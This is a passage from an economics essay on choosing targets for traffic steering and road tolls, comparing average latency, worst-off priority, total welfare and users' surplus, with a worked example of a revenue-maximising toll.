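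Congestion in a market doesn't by itself prove that the state would do better. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* argues that people who favour state action must show why transaction costs would block a voluntary exchange without also blocking the state. A partial answer for roads is that thousands of drivers on the Braess network can't realistically negotiate over who may cross, while an authority needs to set only one toll, on the connecting link. But the authority still has to find the right toll, which can take a long time if it doesn't know how traffic affects delay.

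The operator of a navigation service often has better data than a local authority and can change its advice within a day. It can also coordinate drivers across city boundaries, which a local authority can't do. These are good reasons to let it carry out a policy, but weaker reasons to let it choose the goal, especially since its business depends on keeping users. Carissimo and colleagues suggest that recommender systems in general could serve a notion of social welfare while also meeting a platform's needs, such as engagement. The two aims may be compatible on many days, but users and cities should know which takes priority when the aims conflict.

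Users could choose the standard themselves, and their agreement matters most when steering would make some of them slower than they expect. They don't have to approve every trip. A driver could accept a rule that sends everyone down the slow road one day in four, because it shortens the average trip, and still dislike it on the slow day. Holding drivers to such a rule would be reasonable if they knew about it in advance and the slow trips really did rotate. But drivers can't consent on behalf of people who live beside the roads, and if every driver had a veto, a few could block almost any change.

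Whoever chooses the standard, the designer may have interests of its own. A company could send drivers past its advertisers' shops, and a public authority could set tolls to raise money. On the single road whose users can stay at home, the toll that raises the most revenue is 1, twice the toll that maximises total welfare.

| | No toll | Toll with the highest revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Share who travel | 2/3 | 1/3 |
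| Average latency | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Total welfare | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Toll revenue | 0 | 0.33 |
| Users' surplus, without refunds | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The authority could truthfully announce that it had halved average delay, even though total welfare would be unchanged and users would have lost three quarters of their surplus. One safeguard is to make the designer publish its target before it starts, and to have someone else report the results by at least one other standard. For a toll, that second standard should include the people who gave up their trips.

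### When each standard is defensible

Average latency is a reasonable target when steering hardly changes who travels, people value time about equally, and the slower trips either rotate among travellers or add little delay. A small adjustment to highway routes could meet these conditions, but a programme that sends the same commuters on long detours would not, even if it saved more time in total.

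Giving priority to the worst off is easiest to defend when a long delay can cause serious harm that money cannot compensate for, as with ambulances. It is also appropriate when the people who would lose time are already disadvantaged. Before adopting this standard, a designer should decide whether "worst off" means worst off on a single trip, over a year of trips, or in life as a whole.

If steering changes whether people travel, or affects people outside the traffic, total welfare is the better standard. The designer then needs credible estimates of the value of trips, and should say how it weighs rich people's time against poor people's. Passing Kaldor's test isn't enough to justify the result to those who lose. The designer should compensate them where it can, or explain why they should accept the loss.

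Users' surplus makes the most sense when the designer acts on behalf of the people who pay the tolls, as a drivers' cooperative does, or when toll revenue leaves the community. It is too narrow for a city that spends the revenue on buses, because it leaves out the benefits to bus passengers.

A designer that lacks a public mandate should ideally leave nobody worse off than without steering. A private navigation service is in this position unless its users have agreed to something else. The requirement is strict when applied to a single day, but much less so over a month or when the designer can refund tolls. The designer must also ensure that the equilibrium it compares against is fair. Otherwise, the rule protects people who already benefit from an unfair one.

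A designer who can't enforce a target and doesn't want to rely on drivers' ignorance should choose a stable one. Stability rules out few targets if the designer can set tolls. But if the designer can only give honest advice to many small players on the Braess network, stability rules out the even split, and the designer has to find another tool or accept the equilibrium.
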